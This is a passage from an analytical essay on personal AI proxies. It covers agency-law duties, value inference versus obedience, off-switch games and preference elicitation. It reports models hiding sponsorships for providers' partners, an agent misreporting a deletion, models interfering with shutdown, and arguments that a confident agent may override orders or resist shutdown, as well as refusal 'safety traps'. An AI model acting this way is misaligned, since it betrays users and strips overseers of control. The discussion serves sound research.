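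The case was about who gains access to a website, so it doesn't establish what an AI proxy owes its user or when the proxy exceeds her authority. The judges noted that there was little or no case law on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. Two laws cover related questions, but neither gives the software a duty of loyalty. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviews it. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

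The traveller can sue a human agent who disobeys her and buys the wrong ticket, but if her AI proxy makes the same purchase, no court would find that the proxy had breached a duty to her. Any claim she has must be against a company or the airline. This is why some researchers want to train an agent's duties into the software and others want to impose them on its provider.

### Legal standards as instructions

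Nay (2023) proposed the first approach in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*. Nobody can write down how an AI system should act in every situation, but lawyers have a similar problem with contracts and handle it with broad standards. A prompt that requires a model to act as a fiduciary could convey much that a list of instructions would omit.

Nay illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI financial adviser. Its client wants a comfortable retirement but instructs it to maximise her wealth, so it takes enormous risks. The designers change the goal to a high probability of reaching a minimum level of wealth. The next client becomes rich on paper but can't sell her assets without destroying their value. Both times, the adviser pursued a measure that was close to what the client wanted but not the same. A fiduciary standard might have helped because it would have directed the adviser to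 the client's purpose, and centuries of court decisions give examples of what that standard requires.

To test whether models could recognise fiduciary obligations, Nay built thousands of questions from US court opinions. OpenAI's latest model at the time, almost four years ago, answered 78% correctly, up from 73% for its previous release. A model from OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper scored 27%, which was worse than random guessing. The trend supported Nay's prediction that more capable models would understand legal standards better.

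However, the test measured knowledge of the standard, and dishonest brokers often know the rules very well. A model with a high score can tell which fare a loyal agent would choose, but it might still choose a different one if its developer had told it to prefer that one.

### Loyalty to more than one master

That possibility is central to Cheong and colleagues' objection. Agency law assumes a principal and an agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it and the developer who built the product, as well as the user. The user usually can't see the others' instructions. A proxy might choose a particular airline's flights because of a commercial agreement, and the traveller might never learn that there were better flights.

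Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and pays $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. Checking the purchase against the user's price limit would not reveal anything wrong, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

A 2026 study by Wu and others, cited by Cheong and colleagues, provides evidence that models behave this way when developers tell them to. It examined 23 language models in commercial recommendation tasks. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They even promoted payday loans when their system prompts (developer instructions that users don't normally see) told them to.

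Legal scholars have also considered whether an AI agent could be a subagent, meaning an agent appointed by another agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines LitAI, a literary agency whose software pitches books for new authors. To be LitAI's subagent, the software would have to be personally answerable to the author and put her interests ahead of LitAI's. But it has no money to pay damages, and LitAI's instructions override the author's. The paper concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for LitAI to be the agent and take full responsibility for what the software does.

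Some of this control by others is desirable. A proxy loyal only to the traveller might forge a doctor's note to get her a refund. *Law-Following AI* (2025) calls such systems "AI henchmen", which break the law when it serves their principals and obey it only when the risk of being caught is too high. The paper proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights or legal personhood, and that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders. Its case is strongest for high-stakes uses such as government, and it leaves open whether other uses justify such requirements.

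Human agents also serve their principals within limits. A lawyer who refuses to forge evidence isn't disloyal to the client. The loyalty objection is therefore much weaker against a provider's rule forbidding fraud than against its deal with an airline. Section 8.06 of the Restatement helps to distinguish the two by setting conditions for a principal's consent to a conflict of interest. The agent must act in good faith and disclose the material facts, and the consent must cover a specific transaction or a type of transaction that both could expect in the ordinary course of the work. A sentence buried in a provider's terms of service, permitting it to "work with partners", seems to fall well short of these conditions. A message saying that the provider earns $15 if the traveller picks this airline, and that another airline is $25 cheaper, would come much closer to meeting them.

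### Disclosure and accountability

Cheong and colleagues also doubt that AI agents can report honestly on their work. Human agents can usually tell a principal what they did and why, but a language model's account of its reasoning may leave out what affected its answer. Researchers have changed a model's answers by altering the position of the correct option in the examples it saw, and the model then gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the position. In another case, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had removed them only from a memory file, and they remained in the text of the current session.

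This is a serious problem if the traveller depends on the proxy's own explanation, but software can record many of the facts she needs, including which fares the proxy saw, which instruction it received and what it bought. Those records would show the $425 offer in Riedl and Desai's example, whatever reason the proxy gave for ignoring it. They would be less useful if the provider had removed cheaper sellers before the proxy began its search.

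The objection about accountability is that penalties can't deter software. A human agent who cheats may lose money, clients or a licence, but an AI agent has none of these to lose. It is also hard to identify the human responsible, because the harmful choice may have resulted from training, a developer's prompt or a tool the agent used. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that providers can use their terms of service to limit damages or force customers into arbitration.

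None of this requires a human agent if the law can make a company pay. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain harms, so the injured person need not prove fault, and shifting the burden of proof to a defendant who controls the relevant records. Their example is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which combines strict liability for defects with presumptions that help the side with less information. They also propose statutes that divide duties among the companies in advance, as American law on investment advice does for advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that hidden parties undermine the aims of agency law, but argues for adapting agency law's tools to deal with those parties. *Governing AI Agents* likewise argues that new technical and legal infrastructure is necessary.

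### Agency law as a design specification

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, accept that software differs from a human agent and conclude that engineers should control it differently. They use agency law as a list of harms to prevent and goals to meet, then look for technical ways to do so. They rely partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use specific functions of another. For example, the traveller's payment service could reject any charge above $400, and the airline could require her approval before it issues a ticket. A human agent obeys a spending limit partly from fear of the consequences, but the proxy can't exceed a limit that the payment service enforces.

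Desai and Riedl also want developers to include loyalty and conflicts of interest in alignment training, which adjusts a model to behave as its developers intend. Existing training has focused on making models helpful, honest and harmless, and a model could appear to be all three while favouring its provider's partners. They want agents to explain themselves in ways that help users prevent mistakes as well as correct them. Before paying, a proxy could show the traveller the fare, the refund terms and any commission.

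Some of these measures require her to trust the provider more than others do. A $400 limit at her bank works even if the proxy is disloyal, but it can't stop the proxy from paying $390 for a ticket available elsewhere for $320. Loyalty training could prevent that purchase, but the company doing the training may be receiving the commission. Someone other than the provider would have to test whether the proxy chooses differently when a commission is available, and the provider would need a reason to fix the problem if it does. A legal duty of loyalty, with damages that the provider's terms of service could not exclude, would give it that reason.

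## When inferring values beats obeying orders

Even a perfectly loyal proxy would receive some mistaken orders. People tick the wrong box, misread a fare or give instructions when they are tired. A proxy that always obeys the traveller will carry out all her mistakes, while one with a good model of her values could avoid some of them.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out mathematically when inferring a person's values does better than obeying their orders. They point out that a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches it to manual driving by accident.

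### A person who sometimes gives the wrong order

In their model, a person supervises a robot, which can be any autonomous system. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both pursue the person's reward, and the robot has no other goal. The robot can see each action's features, such as a ticket's price and departure time, but only the person knows how much weight each feature has, so the robot has to learn the weights from her orders. An action's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The weights never change, which is a strong assumption about a real person.

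The probability that the person orders an action *a* is proportional to exp(*R*(*a*)/β), where *R*(*a*) is the action's reward and β (beta) measures how noisy her orders are. If β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and if it is very large, she orders almost at random. In between, she makes serious mistakes less often than trivial ones.

Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from what they do. The second robot uses all the person's orders so far to estimate how much weight she gives each consideration, then chooses the action that scores best on that estimate. It treats her latest order as just one more piece of evidence, whereas under the authority argument an order also changes what the proxy must do.

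A robot's obedience is the probability that it does what the person ordered. Its autonomy advantage is how much more reward she gets, on average, from the robot's choice than she would from her order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can improve on her orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

### Three cheap tickets and a refundable one

Suppose the traveller has a fixed preference for one type of ticket. The type she prefers is worth 1 to her, the other is worth 0, and β is 1. She then orders the type she prefers with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.73, and the other with probability 0.27. The first probability is *e* (about 2.72) times the second, so each order multiplies the odds that she prefers that type by *e*.

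The proxy starts with even odds on which ticket its principal prefers. Her three orders for the cheap ticket multiply the odds that she prefers it by *e*³, and her order for the refundable one divides them by *e*. That leaves odds of *e*², or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.88. Buying the cheap ticket therefore has an expected reward of 0.88, compared with 0.12 for obeying her order for the refundable one, so the proxy overrides that order.

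In this simple case, the proxy follows the majority of her orders. It would buy a refundable ticket only after she had ordered one three times in a row, and even then only if it settled ties in favour of her latest order.

Over many such travellers, the proxy's disobedience leads to better results on average. The table shows how the proxy would do at two noise levels, with the same ticket values and rule for ties.

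| | Autonomy advantage at the third order | Autonomy advantage in the long run | Obedience at the third order | Obedience in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 80% | 73% |
| β = 2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |

The more erratic the traveller, the more the proxy can eventually help her, because it has more mistakes to correct. But her orders are also worse evidence of what she wants, so the proxy takes longer to learn. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

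They also proved more generally that the optimal robot averages over all the weights the person might have, treating those that fit her orders as more likely, and that on average it never does worse than an obedient robot. This is because it can always obey, and it does something else only when it calculates that she would be better off.

The optimal robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes a mistake, the robot can rule out any weights under which one of her orders would be wrong. All the remaining weights rank her latest order first, so the robot carries it out. If she does make mistakes, any robot whose estimate converges on her true weights will eventually gain the largest possible advantage over one that always obeys, and will then obey her only when her order is the best one.

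These theorems count only the reward from the chosen action. In the traveller's case, overriding her gains 0.76 on average, on a scale where getting the right ticket is worth 1. If being overruled bothers her more than that, the proxy should obey her even though it is probably right about the ticket. Anyone who accepts the model would therefore have to include her dislike of being overruled among the things she cares about. A defender of instructions would object to putting any numerical value on her right to decide.

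### When the value model leaves something out

Now suppose the traveller ordered the refundable ticket because a relative is ill and she may have to stay at home. If she is more likely than not to cancel, the refundable ticket is cheaper on average, so her order was correct. But the proxy's model has no feature for illness or the chance of cancelling, so the proxy can only interpret the order as a mistake.

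The 0.88 probability that she prefers the cheap ticket is therefore misleading, because it assumes that she has one fixed preference and departs from it only by accident. More data of the same kind would make the error worse. After ten orders for cheap tickets and one for a refundable ticket, the proxy would be more than 99.9% certain that the refundable order was a mistake.

Milli and colleagues simulated this type of misspecification by giving some robots too few features and others too many. They drew the person's weights and the features of each action at random from normal distributions, with 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2.

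Robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, because each extra feature gives a robot another way to explain a surprising order. They still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and eventually reached the largest possible advantage over it. A designer who isn't sure whether relatives' health affects bookings should therefore include it as a feature.

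A robot's obedience also depends on how it estimates a person's values. The optimal robot starts with beliefs about what people tend to want, while a maximum-likelihood robot uses only the person's orders, picking the weights that make them most probable. Milli and colleagues proved that the maximum-likelihood robot is at least as likely to follow her first order as any other robot that infers her weights. It also doesn't need to know how error-prone she is.

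For example, suppose market research suggests that four in five customers prefer refundable tickets. With a β of 1, the optimal proxy calculates from the traveller's four orders a 65% probability that she prefers the cheap ticket, so it overrides her. With a β of 2, the probability is 40%, so it obeys. Its decision depends on a guess about how careless she is. A maximum-likelihood proxy would override her in both cases because she has ordered more cheap tickets than refundable ones. It is more consistent, but just as wrong about the sick relative.

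Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it received. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good model should nearly always find that it would have, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of values. If it often finds that it would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features without harming the others.

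The test works when the person gives an order that no preference in the model could explain. Suppose the proxy considers only price and the airline offers tickets at $200, $320 and $600. Someone who likes low prices would choose the first, and someone who likes high prices would choose the last. An order for the $320 ticket would show that something else matters, such as the refund terms. But if there are only two tickets, either order fits one of those preferences, so the test can't reveal a missing factor. It would also fail if the relative fell ill after the trial period.

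Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their simulated people make only random mistakes, whereas real people also have systematic biases, which are harder to deal with.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered a system that has no prior information about what mistakes a person makes. They modeled the person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and errors. They then asked whether the system could infer what she wanted from a complete description of what she would do in every situation.

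The traveller's values can't be inferred from her purchases alone, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour. Her purchases could come from someone who wants to save money and chooses sensibly, someone who wants to waste money but always does the opposite of what would achieve this, or someone who wants nothing and buys tickets out of habit. These explanations predict the same purchases, so watching her buy more tickets won't help to choose between them.

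Scientists often resolve such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this fails here. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it, and found that the explanation that she wants nothing is among the simplest. The explanation that reverses her wants is about as simple as the sensible one, because the program only has to put a minus sign in front of both her wants and her planner.

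They also argue that an accurate explanation is probably long. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and errors would have to include many details like this.

A digital twin that predicted the traveller's every purchase perfectly could stand in for her if the aim were to do whatever she would do. To correct her mistakes, it would also need to know which purchases were mistakes, and her behaviour alone can't show that.

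People still judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, that they can't have derived from observation alone. Using the noise parameter β involves an assumption of this type, that errors are random and serious ones are rare. The factor of *e* in the traveller's case depends on that assumption as well as on her orders. Taking her at her word also involves an assumption, but she was relying on that one when she gave the order.

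A proxy doesn't need perfect assumptions if small errors in them cause only small errors in its conclusions. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that inferring values from behaviour is highly sensitive to many plausible errors in the model of behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of such errors. For example, most models assume that people are neutral about risk, but many people aren't. A proxy using such a model could conclude that a traveller who pays extra to avoid a small chance of losing $200 is careless. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which better models of behaviour reduced the errors, so these problems are a reason to be cautious about value models but not to abandon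 them.

Proxies built on language models have an advantage that these theorems leave out. They learn from a great deal of writing in which people explain and criticise one another's choices, so they probably pick up many of the shared assumptions. But they have trouble applying them to individuals. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tested five language models with six methods of inferring what a user wants. The models reliably recovered details that users had stated, but struggled to fill in details that depended on unstated preferences. They did worst when applying a preference to a type of choice that didn't appear in the user's history, such as inferring from someone's other bookings that they would want an affordable hotel.

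Better records may help with missing features. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that records how credible each preference is, where it applies and whether the user has changed or withdrawn it. When a user orders dinner, the system tells the agent about their bland diet and the hospital where they are working late. It keeps a one-off request for oat milk on file but doesn't apply it. In tests with two families of agents, the system made personalised actions more consistent than giving the agent the user's full history did. If a similar record showed that the traveller bought cheap tickets for trips she was sure to take, her proxy would be much less likely to mistake her new order for a slip.

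### The off-switch game

A proxy with a flawed value model would do less harm if it let the traveller stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to allow this. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't certain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

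If the human is rational, the robot never loses by waiting for her decision, because she will allow the action if it is good for her and stop it if it is bad. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

An AI gains less from asking its principal when it is already confident about what they want. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that its value to her is between −40 and 60, with every value equally likely. Booking it immediately is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is already 90% sure that she will like the hotel. Booking is then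 worth 40 and asking 40.5, so asking is only slightly better.

This small advantage can disappear if Alice makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They proved that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences has no reason to wait unless she is perfectly rational.

The traveller's proxy faces the same problem. Compared with buying the refundable ticket as ordered, buying the cheap one gains 1 if she prefers it and loses 1 if she doesn't. If the probability that she prefers it is 0.88, buying it without asking is worth 0.88 − 0.12, or 0.76. If she would answer correctly with probability *r*, asking is worth 0.88*r* − 0.12(1 − *r*), or *r* − 0.12. This exceeds 0.76 only if *r* is greater than 0.88. The proxy will therefore ask only if it trusts her answer more than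 its own value model, even if asking takes no time or effort. If it expects her answers to be right only as often as her orders, which is 73% of the time, it won't ask.

That expectation is probably wrong in practice. If the proxy asks, "You usually buy the cheap ticket. Do you want the refundable one this time?", she has a reason to check, so her reply should be more reliable than her original order. A proxy that uses the same β for both will ask too rarely.

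Still, Neth shows that a confident assistant can stop asking because of a slight doubt about the answer it would get. In the example where Rob is 90% sure, he will book without asking if he thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer will be misleading, perhaps because she mishears the question or doesn't know what she wants. Rob could also ask her and then book the hotel anyway, because the value of information gives him a reason to hear her answer but not to follow it.

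Milli and colleagues' theorems suggest a defence of Rob, since he may serve Alice better by ignoring her if she is unreliable. Neth accepts that ignoring her is reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs about her are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly. If Rob's deference depends on his initial beliefs, designers have to specify those correctly instead, which is probably just as hard.

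A robot with no idea what the human wants can't select a useful action to propose, so designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that increased its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

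A robot can also have good reason not to wait for a perfectly rational human if it knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has to delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code gains 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and loses 1, but new code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5.

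If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which gains 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 7/4. The assistant does better by acting alone because it can't tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if it could tell her everything it observed, she could make all the decisions without any loss. A proxy that knows about the traveller's card insurance can tell her about it in one sentence, so its extra knowledge is a reason to inform her rather than overrule her. Partial communication is less reliable and can even make the assistant defer less.

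### A proxy that has learned enough to stop deferring

The off-switch game gives a robot a reason to defer while it is uncertain about the human's values. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that this reason disappears once the robot has learned all it can. The robot then learns nothing new from the human's attempt to stop it, and it will act on its estimate of her values just as a robot that began with a fixed goal would act on that goal.

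Arbital describes an AI that considers three possible accounts of what humans value. It starts to act on the first, then sees its programmers reaching for the shutdown button and concludes that the first account must be wrong. The other two are now equally likely. If no single plan does well under both, the AI may prefer to shut down, because the humans know which account is right and will act on it.

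But the AI could also avoid being shut down, study the humans until it knows which account is right, and then act on that. If it is more capable than they are, it may expect this to work out better than leaving the matter to them. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they noted that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide.

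A personal proxy usually has other evidence of what its principal wants, such as ten years of email. If the traveller told it to stop, it could decide that her old emails were better evidence than her new instruction, read them, and then buy the ticket.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute as an objection raised by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute against Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The article gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, not about the more important question of whether to make paperclips at all.

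One reply is that a robot that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer to them. If it resists shutdown because shutdown would be worse for them, it is right by their own values. On this view, the danger comes from a robot whose initial range of possibilities left out what people actually want, and the remedy is to widen that range. The reply is right about the source of the danger, but the traveller can't tell whether her proxy is certain because it understands her or because it has left out her sick relative. In both cases, it would dismiss her order as a mistake.

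Another reply is that a proxy should never become certain, because people keep encountering new situations and changing their values. That is true of a well-designed proxy, but the robot in Milli and colleagues' model treats the person's weights as fixed, so it would interpret a change in values as noise. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that designers should expect errors in their first version and want it to accept correction despite them. It extends Milli and colleagues' model to robots that have the wrong reward function and may not be uncertain about the part that needs correcting.

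### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that deference in the off-switch game weakens if the agent is overconfident or the human's decisions are too irrational. Other recent work has mostly tried to make the robot's uncertainty more realistic or to give the robot a separate reason to defer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) does both. It proves that a robot will remain under the supervision of a human with limited rationality only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, instead of relying on a single best guess. By this standard, a note such as "prefers cheap fares" is a poor value model, even if it is usually right.

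They also point out that a person can look more irrational than she is when two options differ in ways she can't compare. If she has to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The traveller might be unable to compare saving $120 with having peace of mind. A proxy that assumes she always has a definite preference would see her changing choices as mistakes and trust her orders less. One that allowed for incomparable options would not count those changes against her.

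To make shutdown reliable, Benavoli and colleagues give it lexical priority, so an instruction to shut down outweighs any benefit from continuing the task. The robot can then be certain of its value model and still stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses separate priorities, and proves that a small set of them is enough to make an agent corrigible, or willing to accept correction and shutdown, in a version of Garber and colleagues' game.

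Training a model to follow such priorities is a separate problem. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments in which several language models from 2025, including GPT-5, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's messages.

It also matters which instructions take priority over a personal proxy's value model. If all of them do, the proxy obeys blindly and carries out every slip the traveller makes. If only "stop" does, she can prevent the cheap purchase when she notices it in time, but the proxy can still ignore her order for the refundable ticket. A compromise would let the proxy use its value model to delay or question an order, but not to replace it with a different purchase. This gives up some of the advantage of autonomy, since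 the proxy can't correct a slip when she doesn't reply. In return, a feature missing from the value model can delay her or lose her a fare, but can't by itself make her pay for a ticket she didn't order.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) suggests three ways to decide when a machine should consider not complying. Designers can list the commands it must refuse, set a threshold for bad outcomes, or have the machine learn from experience which commands to question. The traveller could read and correct a list or a threshold, such as "check with me before losing more than $100". A learned rule could cover cases that nobody anticipated, but it would have the same problems as the value model.

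A proxy that refuses too often can also fail its principal. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models an assistant that can override a human's instructions to prevent harm that the human can't see. In some situations, the assistant falls into a "safety trap", where it avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves the human's goal. For example, a proxy that found something wrong with every fare would avoid buying the traveller a bad ticket but would never book her trip to Lisbon.

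## Telling a proxy what you want or showing it

A proxy that never overrides an order still has to know something about its principal's tastes, because orders leave gaps. Someone who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. may get an extremely long layover they never thought to rule out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives this example and compares two ways to fill the gaps. The principal can describe their preferences in words, or the agent can look at the principal's past choices.

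### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang had people choose between pairs of lotteries. One pair offered $2 for certain or a 50% chance of $4. Both options pay $2 on average, so the choice depends on how someone feels about risk.

After 13 of these choices, participants wrote a prompt describing their preferences to an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their choices as they wrote. The agent's decisions could determine their bonus. They then made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that these would be used to score the agents.

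For each person, Ellis and Huang set up one agent with the earlier choices and another with the prompt, and counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted. They published results for 147 people in April and for 267 people in September. The table gives the September averages for agents that ran on Claude.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices matched | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
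| Nothing | 65% | 8.5 |
| The person's own prompt | 71% | 9.2 |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% | 9.5 |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% | 9.6 |

An agent that knew nothing about the person did fairly well because many people choose alike, especially when one lottery is plainly better. With the prompt, an agent got less than one more question in 13 right, and with the person's past choices it got slightly more than one. An agent shown just two past choices did as well as one given the whole prompt.

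These gains are small, but there may not have been much more to gain, because people aren't perfectly consistent and even an excellent predictor will get some of their choices wrong. In the April version, a standard economic model that estimated each person's attitude to risk from the same 13 choices matched 76% of their new choices, which was statistically no better than the agent given those 13 choices.

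### Why the prompts did worse

The prompts may have done worse because people described themselves badly or because Claude made poor use of good descriptions. Ellis and Huang found evidence that poor descriptions were the main reason. In the April version, they had Claude use each prompt to "predict" the 13 choices its writer had already made. Claude matched only 69% of them, even though the writer could see all 13 while writing the prompt.

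They also gave Claude each person's choices, along with the instructions that participants had received, and had it write the prompt instead. An agent given this prompt did almost as well as one given the choices themselves. A written description can therefore convey most of what the choices reveal, but people and some models have trouble writing a good one. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions in the April version, they were much less useful than Claude's.

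An AI-written description of the principal's preferences could suit a personal proxy well because the principal can read and correct it. If a traveller bought three cheap tickets and the AI wrote "prefers the cheapest fare", she could add "when I'm sure I'm going". She might find that easier than describing her attitude to fares from scratch.

Some people are particularly hard to describe. One pair of lotteries in the experiment offered $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. Another offered a 25% chance of $3 or a 20% chance of $4. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Let *u*(3) and *u*(4) be how much someone values each prize, with winning nothing valued at zero. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, the person takes the certain $3 if *u*(3) is greater than 0.8 × *u*(4). Dividing both sides by four gives the condition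 for taking the 25% chance of $3, so someone who takes the certain $3 should also take the 25% chance of $3.

Many people instead take the certain $3 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4 in the second. If such a person writes "I like to play it safe", an agent that follows the description will probably choose wrongly in pairs like the second. But the record of their choices includes an example of them switching to the riskier option.

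Ellis and Huang looked for four inconsistencies of this kind. In the April version, 24% of participants showed none, and the two agents did about equally well for them. For each additional inconsistency, the match rate was 2.2 percentage points lower for the agent with the choices and 4.4 points lower for the agent with the prompt. Apparently, people whose choices follow a simple rule can state it well enough, while others have more to gain from showing an agent their choices.

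### Picking the better agent

Participants also had to choose which of the two agents would act for them. Only 56% picked the better one, which isn't reliably above chance.

In the April version, 85% of participants chose an agent that they believed to be at least as accurate as the other, but many of those beliefs were wrong. People who chose the agent with the prompt expected it to be 7.3 percentage points more accurate on average, but it was 4.1 points less accurate. When participants explained their decisions, 77% mentioned the AI's abilities and only 50% mentioned their own ability to communicate, which was the main limit on that agent's accuracy.

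They also had little information, since they chose before either agent had done anything. Because the average gap between the agents was less than half a question out of 13, luck must have played a large part in which one did better for any particular person.

### When the description and the choices disagree

A real proxy will often have both kinds of information, so Ellis and Huang also tested an agent that had both the prompt and the choices. With Claude in the April version, it matched 72% of new choices, fewer than the 75% matched by the agent that had only the choices in that sample.

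The loss came from the quarter of cases in which the prompt and the choices led to different predictions. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases in the September version, while GPT did so in 49%.

How much accuracy Claude loses by favouring the prompt depends on how much worse the prompt is when it conflicts with the choices. Each question has only two options, so exactly one of the conflicting predictions is right. The April gap of about four points between the two agents came entirely from the quarter of cases in which they disagreed. The choices, though more accurate, must therefore have been right in only about 58% of conflicts, and the prompt in about 42%.

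Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training may make Claude follow people's statements more strictly. They add that prioritizing statements in this way may be appealing for safety, even though it somewhat reduces accuracy. The authority argument supports this priority when the statement is an order, but "I tend to be cautious" is not an order.

### Descriptions, orders and mistakes

Participants wrote their prompts before they saw the new lotteries, so they could describe their tastes but couldn't say what to choose in a particular case. If someone had been able to write "take the certain $3 in question nine", an obedient agent would have matched their choice unless they changed their mind. The experiment therefore compares two sources for a model of someone's values. It gives a proxy no reason to trust a purchase history over an order for the case at hand. When the traveller orders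 the refundable ticket, she has already made the kind of choice the agents were trying to predict.

A prompt could still contain a general rule, such as "always take the higher average payment", which is a standing instruction. Someone who wrote that and later chose the lower average might have changed their mind, made an exception or misread the numbers. In each case, an agent that followed the rule fails under this scoring.

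The match rate has this problem in general, because whatever people chose later is counted as what they wanted. In one of the new pairs, the first lottery paid $1 or $2 and sometimes nothing, while the second always paid at least $1 and paid $3 half the time. Anyone who picked the first had almost certainly misread the question, but if an agent picked the second for them, its choice counted as a mismatch.

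The same doubt applies to the results for inconsistent people. The agent given their choices represented them better if they really do care more about certainty than expected utility theory allows. But if they would be embarrassed by the switch once somebody explained it, part of that agent's advantage came from copying a mistake. We can't tell which is true from the choices alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for inferences from behaviour.

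Lotteries also make learning from choices look easier than it often is, because the new pairs closely resembled the old ones and the screen displayed the odds. Ellis and Huang point out that their setting leaves out known reasons why people's words and behaviour differ, such as the pull of immediate rewards and the wish to make a good impression. Someone may say that they want to cook more and then order takeaway four nights a week, and a proxy that learned only from the orders would keep ordering takeaway. On the other hand, 13 choices are very little data compared with the long survey histories behind some digital twins.

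### A market run by agents

The agents in the lottery experiment had nobody to bargain with, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put agents into a market where they traded their principals' belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each interview took less than ten minutes, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent.

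Every agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised goods on the company's messaging platform, made offers and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. The agents traded without consulting the people they represented, which Anthropic says isn't how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world. Participants were still broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

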